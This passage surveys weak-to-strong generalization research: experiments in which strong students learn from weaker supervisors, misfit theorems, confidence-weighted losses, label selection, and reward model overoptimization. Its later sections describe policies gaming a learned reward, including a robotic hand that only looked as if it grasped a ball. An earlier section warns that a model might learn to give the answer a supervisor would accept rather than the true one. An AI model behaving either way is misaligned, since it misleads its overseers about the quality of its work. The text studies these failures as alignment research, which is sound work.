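A pretraining experiment in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) supports this argument. The students were language models trained to match other models' next-token probabilities on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. Students larger than their teachers temporarily reached a lower loss on real text than the teachers did. With more tokens, the students' loss rose again until it matched the teachers'. The paper adds that the argument explains only why the students end up matching their teachers, not how they first overtake them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical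 conclusion for linear regression, where an intermediate number of weak labels is best.

The second premise holds because a model's answer depends only on the input, which makes its mistakes predictable. Random mistakes can't be predicted from the input. If each label has an independent 60% chance of being right, the student minimizes its loss by giving the true answer a probability of 60%, so it always picks the true answer. Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake. They first built supervisors that used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce their mistakes exactly. Students trained on these supervisors' labels were hardly more accurate than the supervisors. They then flipped true labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as those from the supervisors. Students trained on the flipped labels became far more accurate than the labels.

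In ordinary fine-tuning, a large model can evidently have the capacity to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes without learning them from a modest number of examples. The team found that on questions the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller ones did, even without early stopping, and cross-entropy showed the same trend. If capacity determined how well a student imitates, the largest students should have agreed most. (On a yes/no question, disagreeing with a wrong answer is the same as being right, so this result partly restates the gain in accuracy.) Earlier work on *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs, had also found that networks are surprisingly bad at matching each other's predictions, even with capacity to spare.

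The argument is about what happens with enough training, so this doesn't refute it, but large pretrained students may need a great deal of training to reach that point. How much they need depends on how hard the supervisor is to imitate, as another of the team's experiments showed. The team stated the supervisor's label in every prompt, so that the student could match the weak labels by repeating it. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

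### How much of the gap the students recovered

In the main experiments, the students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls |
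| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

In the chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors found the right move less often than the same model did without fine-tuning. Performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't show this because it measures a student's improvement over its supervisor, not over the same model before fine-tuning.

Reward modeling is the closest of the three to what developers do in practice. The team concluded from its low PGR that today's training on human preferences will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They could not explain why the PGR was so much lower than on the language tasks.

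### Overfitting to the weak labels

The team also tracked the reward models' true accuracy during training. When the student was a little larger than its supervisor, accuracy typically rose throughout. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

The student is learning which mistakes the supervisor tends to make. It can't be memorizing its examples, as in the usual kind of overfitting, because every example is new during the first epoch. The supervisor makes the same kinds of mistakes on held-out data, so learning them also improves the student's predictions of weak labels there. A validation loss computed on weak labels can therefore keep falling while the student gets worse at the task.

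High agreement with the supervisor is another sign of copying. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right, so any agreement beyond that must come from shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues found high agreement on all three kinds of task, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The student in the worked example agrees with its supervisor 70% of the time, 10 points more than the supervisor's accuracy. But it is right 80% of the time, so it fits the true labels better than the labels it learned from. The team saw this in only a handful of cases, after adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident, so the example is more favorable than most of the real results.

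Early stopping helps less than it does with ordinary overfitting. On the language tasks, the team stopped each run according to the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels. Stopping at the highest true accuracy would have raised the median PGR by another 10 percentage points. That would have been 15 points better than training to the end, so stopping by weak labels achieved only about a third of the possible gain. On reward modeling, stopping by true labels added about 5 points. These gains are probably a little too large because, as with the EEG checkpoints, the comparison uses the best of several noisy scores. This method also requires true labels, and the team itself calls it cheating.

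In *weak to strong*, a replication, the open-source research group EleutherAI concluded that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student *not* being too good at lowering its loss. The group also argued that people who supervise a superhuman model this way would need a source of truth more reliable than ordinary human labels, if only to check whether the student had generalized as they hoped.

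### Where the analogy may fail

Burns and colleagues name two main reasons why their results may be too optimistic about people supervising superhuman models.

Imitating the supervisor may be easier for future models than it was for the students in the experiment, which had never learned to predict a small language model's answers. A model pretrained on human text gets a lot of practice predicting what people will say, and could learn to give the answer a human supervisor would accept instead of the one better supported by the evidence it has. PGR collapsed when the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, which suggests how bad this could get, though that case is extreme because real supervisors don't put their answers in the prompt.

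The other is that the pretraining data already contained human-level answers. GPT-4's training text almost certainly included simple science questions like those in one of the language datasets, so the weak labels only had to bring out what the student had, in a sense, already seen. Pretraining data won't contain superhuman answers. The photograph experiment partly answers this concern, because its students had learned from images without any class labels and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. But those students were fixed networks with a single new layer on top, and the task was one that people do well.

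### Tests on newer models

Other groups have since reproduced the basic effect with public models. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion). The student beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. On four others, every model was already almost perfect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original language tasks. Their students averaged 75.1% before training, below the supervisors' 79.2%, and 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels. Both groups used a version of the OpenAI team's confidence term, although EleutherAI found only weak evidence that it helped.

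Two more papers tested a plain loss under harder conditions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used test data from a different distribution than the training data. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, with whole worked solutions as the weak labels.

| Experiment | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
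|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, language tasks, 1–3B to 7–9B | 79.2% | 82.5% | 86.3% | 46% |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Llama 1B to 8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 11% |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Qwen 0.5B to 7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30% |
| Shi and colleagues, school mathematics, Llama 8B to 70B | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 7% |
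| Shi and colleagues, school mathematics, DeepSeek 7B to 67B | 48.4% | 62.4% | 75.7% | 51% |

(The PGR for Goel and colleagues comes from their average scores. For Shi and colleagues, the supervisor and ceiling scores follow from the accuracies and PGRs that they report.)

Many of these gaps are only a few points wide, so small changes in accuracy can change PGR a lot. The Llama student's PGR of 7% in mathematics is a gain of about five questions out of 1,319, too few to distinguish from no gain. In the Llama experiment under distribution shift, one more point of accuracy would have added 25 points of PGR. A student trained differently can also beat the ceiling, because the ceiling is the score from only one way of training on true labels. On competition mathematics, Shi and colleagues' two students had PGRs of 36% and 66% with plain training, but both went above 120% after the team removed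 labels that the supervisor gave inconsistently and had the student answer some of the discarded questions.

Goel and colleagues looked at where their students' correct answers came from. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the students were right 72% of the time, presumably because of their own pretraining. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, they were right 42% of the time, which the team attributes to knowledge passing from the supervisor. Some of that 42% may be chance, because two models trained on the same true labels also differ in their mistakes. The students gained more on tasks where their mistakes before training had overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 once the team controlled for the difference in accuracy between student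 and supervisor. So the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one for a given student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes the same point theoretically.

A high PGR on one skill is also weak evidence of a high PGR on another. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, trained single students on eight skills at once, including arithmetic, planning and fact-checking, using models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The students beat their supervisors on average, and did about as well as students trained on one skill at a time. When the team replaced the labels for some skills with those of a smaller, worse supervisor, or removed them altogether, the students' scores on the other skills hardly changed. Bad labels for arithmetic therefore won't harm fact-checking, but good ones won't improve it either, and a developer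 who has true labels for one skill can't use them to verify another. The eight datasets were quite different, though, and closely related skills might well affect each other more.

The student's pretraining also matters. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B on a 1-billion-parameter model's judgments of which responses were more helpful or harmless. The earliest checkpoints, including about the first 15 from Pythia, failed to beat the supervisor. Later checkpoints did, and their accuracy then leveled off and fluctuated. *Linear decodability*, which is how accurately a simple linear classifier can read the right answer from a model's internal activations, predicted the students' success better than pretraining loss did. The comparison somewhat favors linear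 decodability, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of fixed activations, so measuring decodability was close to running the experiment in advance.

Weak supervision can also help during pretraining, as long as the student also trains on real text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on a weighted sum of two losses, one for predicting the true next token and one for matching a teacher's probabilities. Most teachers helped, including many that were smaller than the student or had seen less text, but the weakest made the student worse. Training only to match the teacher generally worked less well than combining the losses. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that directly imitating weaker models limits a strong student to their level and damages its general abilities.

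With one weak teacher, Lu and Liu's student had 1.2% worse perplexity on held-out text than with ordinary pretraining, but its accuracy on 15 benchmarks was 1.3% better in relative terms. The teacher had 0.7 billion parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens, while the student was trained on 50 billion. The accuracy gain is only about half a percentage point and comes from the best of six weightings on noisy benchmarks, so it could easily be luck.

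## Why the student can beat its labels

If a student beats its supervisor, something must have kept it from fitting the weak labels perfectly. That could be which functions the student can express, how long it trains or how many labels it sees. Theorists have worked out versions of all three explanations, and developers have tried to get the same effect deliberately by changing the loss.

### The misfit theorem

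The clearest result is about regression, where models predict numbers and the loss is the squared error. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the student's error on the weak labels its *misfit*. Let $g$ be the truth, $w$ the supervisor and $s$ the trained student, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions over the whole data distribution. They proved that

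$$d(s,g) \le d(w,g) - d(s,w)$$

In words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The student has the lowest misfit of all the students that training could produce.
2. The set of possible students is *convex*, so mixing the predictions of any two of them in any proportion gives another possible student.
3. The truth is in the set.

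The supervisor can be anything. Suppose there are only two inputs, so that a model is a point in the plane whose coordinates are its two predictions. The truth is (1, 0) and the weak labels are (2, 3). The possible students are the points of the x-axis, which means that they can predict any number for the first input but only 0 for the second. The point on the axis closest to the weak labels is (2, 0), so that is the student that training finds. Adding up the squared errors on the two inputs gives:

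| Comparison | Calculation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and truth | 1² + 3² | 10 |
| Student and weak labels (misfit) | 0² + 3² | 9 |
| Student and truth | 1² + 0² | 1 |

The student fully copies the supervisor's error on the first input. It avoids the supervisor's error on the second input because no possible student can make that error.

The three points form a right triangle with the right angle at the student, so the equality 10 = 9 + 1 is the Pythagorean theorem. For any convex set, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from the student toward the truth would also move closer to the weak labels. Convexity makes every point along that step a possible student, so the original student would not have had the lowest misfit. When the angle is wider than 90 degrees, the gain is larger than the misfit. For example, if the possible students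 reached only from 0 to 1.5 on the axis, the one with the lowest misfit would be (1.5, 0), with a misfit of 9.25, an error of 0.25 and a gain of 9.75.

The other conditions matter just as much. Suppose training could produce only two students, (1, 0) and (4, 4), which is not a convex set. The true answer is available, but (4, 4) is closer to the weak labels, so training picks it and the student's error is 25. Now suppose the student can be any point on the x-axis, but the truth is off the axis at (1, 3). The supervisor's error is 1 and the student's is 10, because the student can't represent the y-coordinate that the weak labels got right. The misfit is 9 in this case too, so a developer who sees only the weak labels can't tell whether the student differs from them where they are wrong or where they are right.

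Charikar and colleagues also proved a looser version of the result for when the truth lies slightly outside the student's set and labels are limited. Its extra error terms shrink as the set gets closer to the truth and the number of labels grows.

### The loss that training cannot remove

Under these conditions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the loss that remains at the end of training. If the student could be any point in the plane, training would reach (2, 3) with a loss of zero, and the student would have the supervisor's error of 10. In general, a student flexible enough to match its supervisor on every input does not improve on it.

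This doesn't make a high loss good in itself. The point (7, 0) is also on the axis, and it has a misfit of 34 and an error of 36. The relevant loss is that of the best possible student. Burns and colleagues found something similar when they added random noise to the weak labels. Their students imitated the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to keep a network from fitting its data too closely, didn't help significantly either.

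The theorem applies to the common method of freezing a pretrained network and training only a linear layer on top of it, because the possible students then form a convex set. On synthetic tasks of this kind, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was almost exactly the misfit. This held only while the student had the better representation of the data. When they pretrained both models on very little data, the student, which was the larger model, learned the worse representation, and the misfit measured how much accuracy it lost.

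They also had small models supervise a larger one in predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. Under the theorem, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, so they proposed choosing the student for which this difference is smallest. On one dataset with eight supervisors, this rule picked the student with the lowest true error, 1.07. However, that student's error should have been at most 0.90, and the other seven students also exceeded their limits, so the theorem's conditions did not hold exactly. Measuring the supervisor's error also requires true labels, and a developer who has those could usually test the students directly.

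### Extending the theorem to cross-entropy

Language models train on cross-entropy, not squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved the corresponding inequality:

$$\mathrm{CE}(g,s) \le \mathrm{CE}(g,w) - \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}(g,s)$ is the student's average cross-entropy on true labels, and the misfit is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The truth must again be in the set of possible students, and the set must be convex. This time convexity is an obstacle, because it applies to the probabilities. A standard classifier computes a linear score and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped function. Averaging the probabilities from two such classifiers generally gives a result that no single one can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ classifiers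 on top of the frozen network. The inequality then holds up to an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

The order of the arguments in the divergence also matters. Ordinary training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$, which mainly penalizes the student for giving low probability to answers that are likely under the supervisor. The theorem requires minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$, which mainly penalizes giving high probability to answers that are unlikely under the supervisor. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the standard fine-tuning in the OpenAI experiments.

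Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their method with GPT-2 as the supervisor, three larger GPT-2 models as students and $k = 100$. On all four language datasets, the students had a lower test loss than the supervisor, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, partly because the students couldn't represent the truth; even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. The guarantee is also about loss, so it doesn't ensure that accuracy improves.

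*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity assumption, but its inequality has an additional term that, without convexity, may make the result less favorable to the student.

For the ordinary direction of the divergence, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the student's loss on true labels can be above or below the supervisor's by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,s)}$. This limits the student's possible improvement but doesn't guarantee any. Training reduces this divergence, which lowers the limit on both the possible gain and the possible harm. The paper proves a similar limit for calibration, so a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will be badly calibrated too.

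### Limits from training time and data

The misfit theorem explains little about a large network whose parameters are all trained, because such a network may be able to represent the supervisor's errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) showed in *From Linear to Nonlinear* how a student of this kind can still outperform its supervisor. They studied small networks on artificial data in which each input contains easy signals, hard signals or both, along with random noise. They compare this to a photograph of a dog, where the face is easy to recognize and the tail is harder.

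The supervisor is a linear model that can use only the easy signals, such as a face. It correctly labels photographs that show both a face and a tail, and guesses when there is only a tail. The student can learn about tails from the correctly labeled photographs that show both. It can then recognize photographs with only a tail, even though half of the supervisor's labels for them are wrong.

In their experiment, 30% of the inputs had only hard signals. The supervisor was right 85.1% of the time, about what one would expect from guessing on those inputs and getting the rest right. The student's results depended on the number of weak labels:

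| Weak labels | Result |
|---|---|
| 75 | The student fitted every label and stayed near the supervisor's accuracy on new inputs |
| 2,000 | The student overfitted the labels but still beat the supervisor on new inputs |
| 20,000 | The student became almost perfect on new inputs early on, then got worse with further training |

With 2,000 labels, the overfitting was harmless because the student could memorize a wrong label from the noise in that one input, which doesn't recur in new inputs. With 20,000 labels, the student learned the signals before it memorized the noise. When it performed best, it still disagreed with many of its training labels. Once it had fitted the correct labels, most of the remaining loss came from the wrong ones, and lowering that loss apparently made the student forget the hard signals, so early stopping was essential. Oh and colleagues proved the early success mathematically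 but observed the later decline without proving it.

The claim that a student with zero loss gains nothing is about loss averaged over all possible inputs, so the run with 2,000 labels does not contradict it. A student can fit every weak label in its training set and still disagree with the supervisor on new inputs. To measure the misfit, a developer should therefore use held-out weak labels.

Oh and colleagues also ran tests on images of handwritten digits, some dimmed to make them harder to read. The student's accuracy was 1.4 points below the supervisor's with 500 weak labels, but above it by 2.4 points with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500, and about 0.7 with 2,000 and 2,500. This rise and fall matches their theory, but with five runs per setting and standard deviations of up to four points, the pattern is only suggestive.

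In all of this work, the student has some advantage over the supervisor, but *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that it can win without one. The supervisor and the student are linear regressions with the same features and the same training rule, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student has fewer weak labels than parameters, so many solutions fit the labels, and the training rule selects the one with the smallest weights. This solution can use only the directions spanned by the student's inputs, so it discards part of what the supervisor learned. The student wins if this removes enough of the supervisor's error without removing too much of the true signal. Whether it does depends on the number of labels, and for some data the student wins in two separate ranges of label counts and loses in between. When the student has more features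 than the supervisor, whichever is scarcer, features or labels, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out.

More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model, but they differ on the effect of adding more weak labels. Extra labels do no harm if the student can't express the supervisor's errors, but enough of them will erase the gain if the student is protected only by a shortage of labels or training steps. The evidence from language models favors a shortage, since both the larger students in the distillation experiments and many of OpenAI's reward models eventually got worse with more training. Those results don't distinguish a shortage of labels from a shortage of training steps, because in a single pass every new example is also another step. The theories also come from linear models and very small networks, and nobody has shown which of them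 explains the GPT-4 results.

### Rewarding the student for confidence

If the minimum of the loss is imitation, a developer can change the loss so that the minimum is somewhere else. Burns and colleagues did this by training the student partly on its own answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f_t)$$

In this formula, $f$ is the student's probability of "yes", $f_w$ is the supervisor's, and the second entry in each cross-entropy is the label. $\hat f_t$ is $f$ rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold $t$, and to 0 otherwise. The whole loss equals the cross-entropy with a single mixed label, $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f_t$.

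Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. The plain loss pulls the student toward 0.3 and so toward changing its answer. With $\alpha = 0.75$ and a threshold below 0.8, the mixed label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. The team raised $\alpha$ from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so that the student could learn from the weak labels what the task was before its own answers had much weight in the mixed label.

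With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes and overfitted less. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training would have added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 under the plain loss.

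The method did slightly worse than the plain loss with smaller students, and on some datasets it didn't help. The added term doesn't depend on which answers are correct, so it reinforces a student's confident mistakes as much as its confident right answers. The method also requires a rough estimate of how common each answer is. The team set the threshold so that half the answers in every batch counted as "yes", which made sense because their datasets were balanced. This approach is practical only when there are few possible answers, and it can't be applied directly to written text.

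Other methods worked best on the other two tasks. In chess, the team used a chain of models of increasing size, each of which labeled puzzles for the next. The chain helped most with the largest students, but it improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

### Selecting which labels to trust

Another way to change the objective is to drop the weak labels that are probably wrong, which sets their weight in the loss to zero. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

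Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use a better signal than the supervisor's stated confidence. They train a small network to predict whether a weak label is right from the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer. The network learns from a dataset with true labels, such as one set of multiple-choice questions, and then scores the weak labels on another. The student trains on those with the highest scores. Its accuracy, in percent, compares as follows with training on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels or true labels:

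| Task and student | Before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

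The supervisors had 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Selection helped the OLMo2 student a lot on general knowledge. It added little in mathematics, because random weak labels had already produced most of the improvement, even though the supervisor solved fewer than 5% of the test problems.

The Qwen3 chess student did better with trusted weak labels than with true ones, mostly because of which puzzles the method selected. When the team kept those puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. It scored only 35.9% with a random selection of puzzles that had the same mix of difficulty, so the method's tendency to select easier puzzles doesn't explain the result.

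Selection can still leave a large gap. In chess, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student improved only 76% as much as it would have with true labels. The trust scores also get worse when the task format changes, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. In the chess experiments, the scoring network learned from true labels for the same kind of puzzle, but a developer wouldn't have such labels for a task that nobody can judge. The method also needs the supervisor's activations, so it can't be used directly when the supervisor is a person.

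### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

A developer with several possible supervisors might simply choose the most accurate. The example with the x-axis shows why this can be a mistake. The truth is again (1, 0), and the students are the points of the axis:

| Weak labels | Supervisor's error | Trained student | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 10 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (4, 1) | 10 | (4, 0) | 9 |
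| (1, 5) | 25 | (1, 0) | 0 |

The least accurate supervisor produces a perfect student because the student can't express any of the supervisor's error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves the general result for squared loss. If training finds the closest point in a linear set of possible students, as it does here, the student's error has two parts: the part of the truth that no possible student can express, and the part of the supervisor's error that some possible student can. When several supervisors' labels are averaged, only the errors the student can express need to cancel out.

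No amount of unlabeled data can show which supervisor is best. If the truth in the example were (5, 0), the supervisor at (4, 1) would produce a student with an error of 1, and the one at (2, 3) would produce a student with an error of 9, but the weak labels and the students' predictions would not change. The developer therefore needs some true labels, but perhaps not many. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ true labels, the expected extra error from choosing an imperfect mixture is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$, whatever the student's size.

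These results assume that every candidate student uses the same linear training rule, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. The paper's experiments are all synthetic. In one group of supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction. How strongly the two are correlated among real supervisors is still an open question. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found only a modest link between larger gains and differences in the supervisor's and student's mistakes.

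## Optimizing a learned reward

When a request has no answer key, developers usually train a chatbot on the scores of a *reward model*, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Burns and colleagues' student models closed only about 10% of the gap when trained as reward models on weak labels, and the team never trained a chatbot on their scores. That step makes a reward model's errors matter more, because it trains the chatbot to produce answers that score high, including those scored too high by mistake.

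### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a number, $r(x,y)$. The usual way to fit it, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the predicted probability of that preference is 73% and the loss is 0.31 nats. This is the logistic loss again, with the difference in scores as the margin. A reward model whose loss is close enough to the minimum therefore orders pairs about as well as possible, provided they resemble the pairs in its training data.

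Developers then train the language model, or *policy*, to maximize

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, and $\lambda$ is the price of moving away from it.

A reward model can have a low loss on held-out comparisons and still be wrong about which answers people prefer in other comparisons. The policy can then raise its reward by writing more of the answers that the reward model overrates, without writing better ones. The held-out loss doesn't reveal this, because the comparisons stay the same while the policy's answers change. People's labels can also differ from what they want. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

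### Measuring the rise and fall

*Overoptimization* means raising a proxy past the point where the target stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels as proxies.

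The team then optimized against each small reward model in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the small model's reward kept rising.

To put the results on one axis, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the starting one:

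$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

For best-of-n sampling the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is 1.35 for the best of 16 answers, 2.43 for the best of 1,000 and 3.16 for the best of 60,000. The gold reward, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best-of-n curve gives:

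| Distance $d$ | Calculation | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 × (1 − 0.25) | 1.875 |
| 5 | 5 × (1 − 0.5) | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 × (1 − 0.75) | 1.875 |
| 10 | 10 × (1 − 1) | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5, and at a distance of 10 the whole gain is gone. These constants are only for illustration, since reaching a distance of 5 would require choosing the best of about 200 billion answers. In general the peak is at $\alpha/(2\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

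The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. But a parabola in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for either exact formula.

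Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was gentler. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same distance. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimization about equally well, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. A reward model's loss may therefore help a developer choose among reward models, but it doesn't show when to stop optimizing against the chosen one.

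### Why high scores stop meaning good answers

Gao and colleagues explain their curves with a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest cause is noise. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed around zero. The answers with the highest scores are then partly good and partly lucky, and the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

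$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2. Expected quality still always rises with the score, so this kind of noise wastes effort but never causes a decline.

The policy's answers can get worse when they stop resembling the reward model's training data. If the longer answer was better in every comparison, the reward model may keep scoring answers higher as they get longer, without limit. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, so long that adding more makes them worse. Gao and colleagues expect this departure from the training data to explain most of the decline they measured, and they had seen overlong answers in other experiments.

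A feature can also correlate with quality without causing it. Longer answers in the data, for example, may have been better because they contained more information. A policy can then get the reward for length by adding words but no information, which leaves quality unchanged. The team expected this effect to look much like noise in the curves. Their experiments didn't separate the causes, so this account remains an interpretation, although the fall in gold reward rules out simple noise as the whole explanation.

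### When a penalty on distance is enough

Developers add the KL penalty to keep the policy near answers that the reward model can score reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) writes the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error, and proves that whether the penalty works depends on how common very large errors are.

First suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution over the starting model's answers. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{U/\lambda}$ and rescales. This raises the averages of $V$ and $X$ by $1/\lambda$ each. With $\lambda = 0.5$, quality rises by 2 and the reward by 4. Quality keeps rising as the penalty shrinks. The paper proves that quality can grow without limit whenever the error is independent of quality and *light-tailed*, which means roughly that the probability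 of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size.

Now suppose that the error is *heavy-tailed* and exceeds any large number $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Consider a policy that behaves like the starting model 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives answers whose error is above one million. Its divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02 nats, yet its average reward is more than 1,000 higher. Its average quality is the same, because the error is unrelated to quality. With ever larger errors in ever smaller shares of the answers, the reward grows without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. A fixed penalty on divergence therefore can't stop the policy from raising its reward without improving its answers.

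Capping the reward would rule out such enormous scores. But the positive result also requires the error to be independent of quality, which a cap wouldn't ensure. If very long answers are both overrated and bad, the penalized optimum can still be worse than the starting model.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a larger penalty only made the policy stop sooner. A developer who knows where the gold reward peaks can use the penalty to stop there, but the penalty doesn't raise the peak. The team warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

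### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs it orders correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of policies trained on the reward.

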